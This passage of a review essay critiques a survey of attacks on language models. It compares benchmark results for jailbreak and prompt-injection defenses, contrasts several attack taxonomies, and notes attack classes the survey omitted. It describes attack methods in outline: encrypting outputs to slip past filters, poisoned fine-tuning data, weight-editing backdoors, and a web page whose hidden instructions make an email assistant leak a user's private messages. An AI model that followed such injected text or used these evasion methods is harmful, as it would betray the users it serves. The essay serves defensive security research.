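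The theorem concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real models, whose inputs and outputs have limited lengths, and they give a second argument that does. A capable model can encrypt its answer in a way the user can reverse. Any harmless-looking text could then be an encrypted harmful answer, so a filter that sees only the output would have to block everything or nothing. This argument assumes that the model can encrypt correctly, and it doesn't cover filters on inputs. The survey merges the two arguments, giving encodings as the reason for undecidability.

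Together, the arguments rule out any guarantee that a filter will never make mistakes. A filter could still stop nearly all the attacks people actually attempt, because the arguments don't establish how many mistakes it must make. Virus scanners face the same theoretical limit and are still worth having. A filter can also block anything it can't interpret, though this inconveniences some honest users.

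Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling who has access and monitoring users. Chowdhury and colleagues mention only "specific countermeasures", which leaves out this useful advice.

### Later tests of jailbreak defenses

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), ran the kind of test that the survey lacks. In the 2026 version, they tried nine defenses against 20 attacks on 11 models, with the same 100 harmful requests and the same judges throughout. Five of the defenses work without access to a model's internals. On six models reached through online services, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, these had the following effects:

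| Defense | Attack success rate without and with it | Change in accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 26.5% → 2.7% | −60.6 points |
| Back-translation (reconstructs the request from the answer) | 26.5% → 4.6% | −78.5 points |
| Input filter | 26.6% → 9.9% | −69.0 points |
| JailGuard (compares answers to altered prompts) | 26.6% → 16.5% | −18.2 points |
| SmoothLLM | 26.5% → 22.8% | −2.8 points |

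The three defenses that stopped the most attacks made the models nearly useless. Accuracy fell from 89.2% without a defense to less than 30% with the output filter. But both filters relied on simple lists of words and phrases, so these results don't apply to trained classifiers.

SmoothLLM did much worse than in its own paper. One reason is that Robey and colleagues designed it to stop attacks that add an optimized string, and none of the 16 attacks on the six online models does this. On five open models, where the tests did include such attacks, SmoothLLM reduced the average attack success rate from 37.9% to 30.5%. On the online models, 6.7% of attack prompts got a safe answer without SmoothLLM but a harmful one with it.

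The trade-off between safety and usefulness is not inevitable. PrimeGuard, which handles requests differently according to their apparent intent and risk, reduced attack success on the open models from 37.9% to 6.9%. It lowered multiple-choice accuracy by only 4 points, although it lowered performance on open-ended tasks by 10 to 12 points. A perplexity filter reduced attack success only from 37.7% to 34.9%, but Hong and colleagues used a version that scores answers instead of prompts, so they did not test Jain and colleagues' filter.

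Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *SoK*, tested five defenses against 13 attacks on two small open models. Llama Guard's effectiveness depended heavily on the attack. On Llama 3, it stopped every otherwise successful jailbreak from two of the attacks and none from PAIR. Hidden State Guard, which looks for signs of an attack in a model's internal signals, worked best. It stopped at least 96% of otherwise successful jailbreaks for 11 of the 13 attacks, but less than half for the other two, one that spreads a request over a conversation and one that uses translation.

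Two other studies tested filters described in the survey. *DecipherGuard* (2025) applied ten jailbreak methods to 1,879 unsafe prompts and found that existing guardrails, including Llama Guard, became less effective. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested five lightweight defenses, including self-examination, on ten small models. The defenses helped against simple attacks, but long, elaborate prompts consistently got past them.

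AI laboratories have meanwhile built stronger classifiers for their own products. Anthropic introduced its system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), after people had spent thousands of hours trying to break it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient successor, which government institutes in Britain and the United States helped test. The new system includes classifiers that evaluate a question and its answer together, a two-stage check, and probes that measure the model's internal signals. Evaluating the question and answer together partly addresses Glukhov and colleagues' second argument, because the classifier's input then includes any request to disguise the answer.

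### Defenses against prompt injection

An application can filter the outside material it reads. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. The model already resisted most of the attacks, so the added protection was not worth the drop in completed tasks.

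A more fundamental approach is to keep untrusted data apart from instructions. CaMeL, for example, draws up a plan from the user's request alone, so text in a web page or email can't add steps to it. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense and 2.5% of the time against CaMeL, but the application completed only 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only about 40 test cases, so the difference in attack success between the two defenses may be chance, but the difference in completed tasks is too large to be.

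Ordinary software can also restrict what an agent does. In *LivePI* (2026), no attack succeeded against an agent with two layers of policy checks, and the block rate on a separate set of ordinary tasks was 0.11%. However, the custom rules left out many of the tools in those tasks, so more complete rules might block ordinary work more often.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine setups in which a model had to protect secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary program code that checked the model's answers let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Finding a known secret is much easier than recognizing harmful advice, though, because a program can search for the secret without understanding the text.

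Defenses usually look far weaker against attackers who adapt to them than against fixed attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defenses that let few attacks through on a fixed test let through up to 50% on an adaptive one. The problem was still unsolved in November 2026. None of the defenses in *MetaPI* (2026) combined strong security with strong performance on ordinary tasks.

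### The survey's advice on monitoring, images and explanations

Chowdhury and colleagues recommend real-time systems that examine outputs, flag undesirable content quickly and resist evasion. This was good advice, and Anthropic's classifiers come close to what they describe. But their recommendation mentions only outputs, and later systems also examine questions, internal signals and the actions of agents. Actions need checking too because, as Hong and colleagues note, checking an answer can't undo what a tool has already done.

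For models that take images as well as text, Chowdhury et al. suggest better checks on inputs and "custom defense prompts" (added safety instructions). Better checks are hard to design. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a test of six guardrails for AI systems that act in physical settings, found that simply merging images and text into one check dilutes the warning signs.

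Defense prompts look less promising, at least in tests on text. In Xu and colleagues' study, a safety reminder eliminated at least 62% of each attack's successes on Llama 3, but between 0% and 78% on Mistral, depending on the attack. In Hong and colleagues' tests, an automatically tuned safety prompt raised attack success from 37.9% to 41.2% by their main judge's scores, although a second judge's scores showed no clear effect.

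Chowdhury and colleagues wanted explainability methods that would show developers and users how a model reaches its decisions, in part to expose weaknesses. Their hopes were partly justified. Hidden State Guard and Anthropic's probes use a model's internals, but they only detect patterns that accompany attacks and don't explain the model's reasoning. Access to the internals doesn't guarantee success either. In Hong and colleagues' tests, GradSafe, which looks for signs of an attack in a model's gradients, lowered the attack success rate only from 38.3% to 36.8%.

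## How it compares with other surveys of attacks on language models

Other surveys of attacks on language models appeared before and after Chowdhury et al.'s. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM in the Middle* that their literature search found 81 reviews of the security and privacy of these models. Anyone who relies on one of these reviews for an overview needs to know how its authors found and sorted the papers it covers.

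### Surveys from 2023 and 2024

Chowdhury and colleagues cite at least three earlier surveys, but only in passing. They cite Shayegani and colleagues (October 2023) to explain white-box attacks, Haoran Li and colleagues (also October 2023) to stress the importance of privacy, and Yao and colleagues for the general point that LLMs are vulnerable. They don't compare their "novel taxonomy" with how any of these surveys sorted attacks, so readers have to work out what is new about it.

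The survey by Yao and colleagues is broader than Chowdhury et al.'s. It covers helpful uses of LLMs in security, harmful uses by attackers, and weaknesses in the models, according to *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models*, by Cui and colleagues. Moia and colleagues, who cite the 2024 version, say it also includes attacks on the software around a model, such as running an attacker's code on the host computer.

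Two more surveys appeared in February 2024, a few weeks before Chowdhury et al. posted theirs, which cites neither. According to Cui and colleagues, the survey by Das and colleagues covers many of the same topics (jailbreaks, data poisoning and leaks of personal data), while the one by Dong and colleagues covers attacks, defenses and evaluations for conversation safety. Later in 2024, Yi and colleagues surveyed jailbreaks alone. They sorted attacks by whether the attacker can see inside the model, and defenses by whether they work on the prompt or on the model. Their survey is narrower, but it is easier to place a new paper in it because attacks and defenses are each sorted by a single principle.

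Cui and colleagues organize attacks by when they happen in a model's training. This helps with attacks whose names are misleading. Virtual Prompt Injection, for example, sounds like prompt injection, but the attacker adds poisoned examples to the data used to fine-tune a model. Poisoning 1% of the examples raised the share of negative answers to certain queries from 0% to 40%. Under this scheme, the method clearly belongs under fine-tuning. By the same rule, ProAttack would not have been in Chowdhury et al.'s prompt injection branch.

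Cui and colleagues also explain some defenses that Chowdhury et al. don't. One is adversarial training, in which developers look for the small changes to an input that most disrupt a model's output, then train the model to handle them correctly. Chowdhury et al. list it as a strategy in their conclusion but don't discuss it elsewhere.

Some of the other works that Cui and colleagues recommend include experiments. Xu and colleagues tested nine jailbreak methods and seven defenses on three models, and Yupei Liu and colleagues tested five prompt injections and ten defenses on ten models. These studies cover fewer attacks than a survey does, but their results can show which ones work better under the same conditions.

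### How the authors chose their papers

Chowdhury et al. don't name the databases they searched, their search terms or their reasons for leaving papers out. In the caption of their diagram, they say that they focus on "prevalent methods" and "key works", but not how they chose them. If a paper is missing, readers can't tell whether the authors overlooked it, thought it unimportant or considered it off topic.

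Moia and colleagues were far more explicit. They followed PRISMA, a set of guidelines for reporting systematic reviews, and published the exact search terms that they entered into four databases. They then narrowed down the results:

- The search found 2,217 references, including 214 duplicates.
- They rejected 1,567 of the rest by title or abstract, which left 436.
- They rejected another 199 after reading the full text. The remaining 237 were 81 reviews and 156 papers on particular attacks or defenses.
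- They added 42 papers cited by those they had kept, for a total of 198 papers on attacks and defenses.

Other researchers could repeat this search and would have a fair idea of the step at which a missing paper had dropped out. The search still involved judgment, because Moia and colleagues say they removed 106 papers for lack of substantial discussion based on a "subjective analysis".

Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) wrote *Securing Educational LLMs* for schools and universities. They started with 1,542 articles, kept 60, and found ten more by hand. But their published criteria contradict each other, since one admits preprints and another excludes studies without peer review. This makes the stated procedure less useful, because readers can't tell which rule the authors applied.

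*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, by Natanzi and Tang (2026), falls in between. They started from papers they already knew, followed the citations, and checked the result against lists of threats from standards bodies and industry groups. They say they did not aim to be exhaustive.

The largest collection is in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, for which Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract attacks from 932 papers. They considered only attacks on models already in use, which excludes data poisoning. Their papers came from a database run by the company Promptfoo, which doesn't publish its criteria for including a paper. When Iyer and colleagues checked the database against another survey, they found only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers cited there, although other papers in the database described the techniques from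 all 18 missing ones.

| Survey | Papers | Main way of sorting attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues, March 2024 | More than 30 attack studies, with no stated search | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, data poisoning |
| Zahid and colleagues, August 2025 | 60 of 1,542 articles, plus ten found by hand | Attacks on the model or its infrastructure, then by difficulty |
| Moia and colleagues, September 2025 | 198, mostly from a search with 2,217 results | Threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability |
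| Iyer and colleagues, May 2026 | 932 from an existing database | The attacker's target and the defense the attack gets around |
| Natanzi and Tang, June 2026 | Known papers and their citations | Eight stages in the life of a system |

A survey can search the literature systematically and still cite carelessly. Zahid and colleagues cite the paper that introduced BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, as a source on attacks that combine images and text. Cui and colleagues credit BadEdit, a way of planting backdoors by editing a model's parameters, to a paper on detecting misinformation. Chowdhury et al.'s diagram has unusually many wrong citations for such a small figure, but readers should check the references in the other surveys too.

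### What later authors say about it

Cui and colleagues recommend the survey, along with five other works, to readers who want a broader or more basic introduction than their own. The recommendation is weak evidence of quality, because their one-sentence description closely follows the survey's abstract, including its aims of fostering awareness and inspiring "robust solutions". Like the abstract, the description lists the survey's subjects as adversarial attacks, data poisoning and privacy, rather than the three categories in the taxonomy. The survey is also an odd choice for background reading, because nearly all the attack papers in its summary table date from 2023, when Cui and colleagues' own coverage mostly begins.

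Moia and colleagues describe this survey, like one by Abdali and colleagues, as comprehensive. They mean that it covers several classes of attack, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning, when many others cover only one. They say that their own work covers more classes and also considers whole systems and agents (programs in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks), so a survey they call comprehensive could still have large gaps.

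In a table of earlier surveys, Zahid and colleagues credit Chowdhury et al. with a taxonomy and an account of what attacks can do, but not with coverage of attack vectors (the means by which an attacker gets at a model) or an analysis of risk. They are right about risk but a little harsh about vectors, since Chowdhury et al. do discuss doctored images, translated requests and fine-tuning data. Such yes-or-no ratings depend a great deal on the rater. For example, Zahid and colleagues say that the survey by Yao and colleagues has no attack taxonomy, while Moia and colleagues say that it proposes one.

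It is unclear how much Chowdhury et al. would have gained from a risk analysis like that of Zahid and colleagues. Zahid and colleagues scored each of 50 attacks from 0 to 10 for damage, ease of repetition, ease of use, number of people affected and ease of discovery, then averaged the five scores. Four attacks came out as critical and 32 as high, so the scores do little to help a school decide what to fix first. The paper also makes an arithmetic mistake. Ransomware scores 10, 5, 5, 10 and 5, which averages 7. The paper says that raising the score for ease of repetition to 10 would bring the average to 9.5 and make the attack critical, but the average would be 8, which is still high.

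### One attack under different schemes

Suppose an assistant can read web pages and send email. A user asks it to summarize a page that contains hidden instructions to send some of the user's private messages to a stranger. Attacks of this general kind now occur outside laboratories. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 prompt injections.

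In Chowdhury and colleagues' scheme, this is prompt injection and belongs under objective manipulation, with Abdelnabi and colleagues' attack on Bing Chat. That placement is reasonable, but the survey's description of the Bing Chat attack doesn't mention that the instructions arrive through outside material, which is what a defender most needs to know. The person typing to the assistant is the victim, so training the assistant to refuse harmful requests from its user would not address the attack. The stop sequences and output checks the survey mentions would not limit the assistant's permission to send email either.

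Natanzi and Tang would classify this attack by how the page reached the model. If the assistant looked it up in a collection of documents, the attack belongs to the stage they call retrieval and memory. If the assistant opened it with a browsing tool, the attack belongs to tools and agents. They don't treat their categories as exclusive, so the same attack can appear in both. They also list an attacker who controls outside content as a separate type, with matching defenses: labeling where each text came from, allowing only approved sources, keeping outside text apart from instructions, and giving the assistant only the permissions it needs.

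They call the underlying problem a "confused deputy". The user lends the assistant their authority, and text on the page causes the assistant to use it for somebody else. They propose that outside text may inform an action but must never authorize one. Here, ordinary software would block the email unless the user had separately approved it. They rate an email or browser agent as high priority and a public chatbot without tools as medium priority, even if both run on the same model. Their scheme is the most useful of these to someone designing the assistant.

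Iyer and colleagues use "prompt injection" only for instructions that arrive through outside data, and count instructions typed by the user as jailbreaking. They also sort attacks by target. An attack that succeeds when the model writes something harmful targets the model's safety training, and the defender needs a content filter. An attack that succeeds when the model takes an action targets the system and its tools, and the defender needs access controls and a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the damage).

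It works less well for the email example, because sending private messages to a stranger is both an action and a leak of information, which Iyer and colleagues treat as separate targets. The same problem affects their results. They list no attack types under leaks caused by indirect injection and attribute this to limits in their collection, yet they say that two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test for such leaks. That cell of their table may be empty because they put the attacks elsewhere. There is also no obvious place for a page that only makes the assistant recommend a particular product, since this involves no action, no leak and nothing the model would normally refuse to write.

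Damianakis and Psounis classify an injection by how its text is written to mislead the model, for instance by imitating a message from the application's operator. The same wording gets the same label whether it comes from a user or a web page. The classification could help a developer test an assistant against varied attacks, but not decide what the assistant should be allowed to do.

These authors also disagree about how to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections. Natanzi and Tang say a jailbreak can be a kind of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis say the two overlap but neither contains the other, because an injection needs an operator's or user's instructions to override and a jailbreak doesn't. Chowdhury et al.'s loose definitions were therefore not unusual, and the question was still unsettled in October 2026. The disagreement also means that counts from different surveys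 aren't comparable. Iyer and colleagues found jailbreaking in 712 papers and prompt injection in 192, but a broader definition of injection would narrow the gap.

### What it leaves out

Some of the survey's gaps concern attacks that researchers had studied for years. Natanzi and Tang cite work from 2016 on model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and from 2017 on membership inference (finding out whether a particular text or record was in a model's training data). If a model was trained on a clinic's patient records, for example, membership alone could reveal that someone had been treated there.

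Chowdhury et al. could have included both attacks, which had already been used on language models by the time of the survey. *Model Leeching* described an extraction attack on LLMs in September 2023, and another paper applied membership inference to fine-tuned LLMs that November. Some later surveys give such attacks a prominent place. In *Attack and defense techniques in large language models*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) make model theft one of their main categories, but they leave out data poisoning and most privacy attacks. Their survey would usefully complement Chowdhury et al.'s but could not replace it.

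Supply-chain attacks, which target the model files, software libraries and plug-ins that developers get from others, were also partly known. Natanzi and Tang cite a 2020 paper on backdoors in the weights of pretrained models. By September 2023 other researchers had examined the security of ChatGPT's plug-ins and found ways to run an attacker's code through applications built on LLMs. Chowdhury et al. cover poisoned training data but not models or plug-ins that somebody has tampered with before a company downloads them.

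The survey partly covers retrieval systems, which look up documents and give them to a model along with the user's question. It includes Abdelnabi and colleagues' indirect prompt injections from 2023, but it doesn't treat retrieval as a separate point of attack or consider who can add documents to a collection. Most attacks that poison an agent's stored memories came after March 2024.

Much of the work on agents also came later, so Chowdhury et al. could not have covered it. Iyer and colleagues found that attacks aimed at systems and tools grew from 5% of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 16% in the first half of 2026. The survey would not have prepared readers for two real cases from 2025. In one, an attacker could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything, and in the other, an attacker could run code through GitHub Copilot. More recent work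 also covers the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, in which tool descriptions can contain hostile instructions.

Attacks that make a service slow or expensive are missing too. By 2020, researchers had studied ways to slow down neural networks, but the problem became more serious with models that reason at length before they answer. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack that made such models produce up to 46 times as much reasoning while still giving correct answers, so a user might notice only the delay or a higher bill. None of the six benchmarks they examined tests for such attacks.

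The survey's limitations section accounts for only some of these gaps. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that the field moves fast and that they may have missed "emerging threats". This plausibly explains the omission of tool protocols and attacks on agents' memories, but not of model extraction or membership inference. They also say that defenses may work differently on other models, that attackers will adapt, that defenses can take substantial resources to run, and that they focused on technical questions more than ethical and social ones. These caveats would apply to almost any survey in the field. They don't mention the lack of a search procedure, or explain why a study they call "comprehensive" leaves out supply-chain attacks and other well-established topics.
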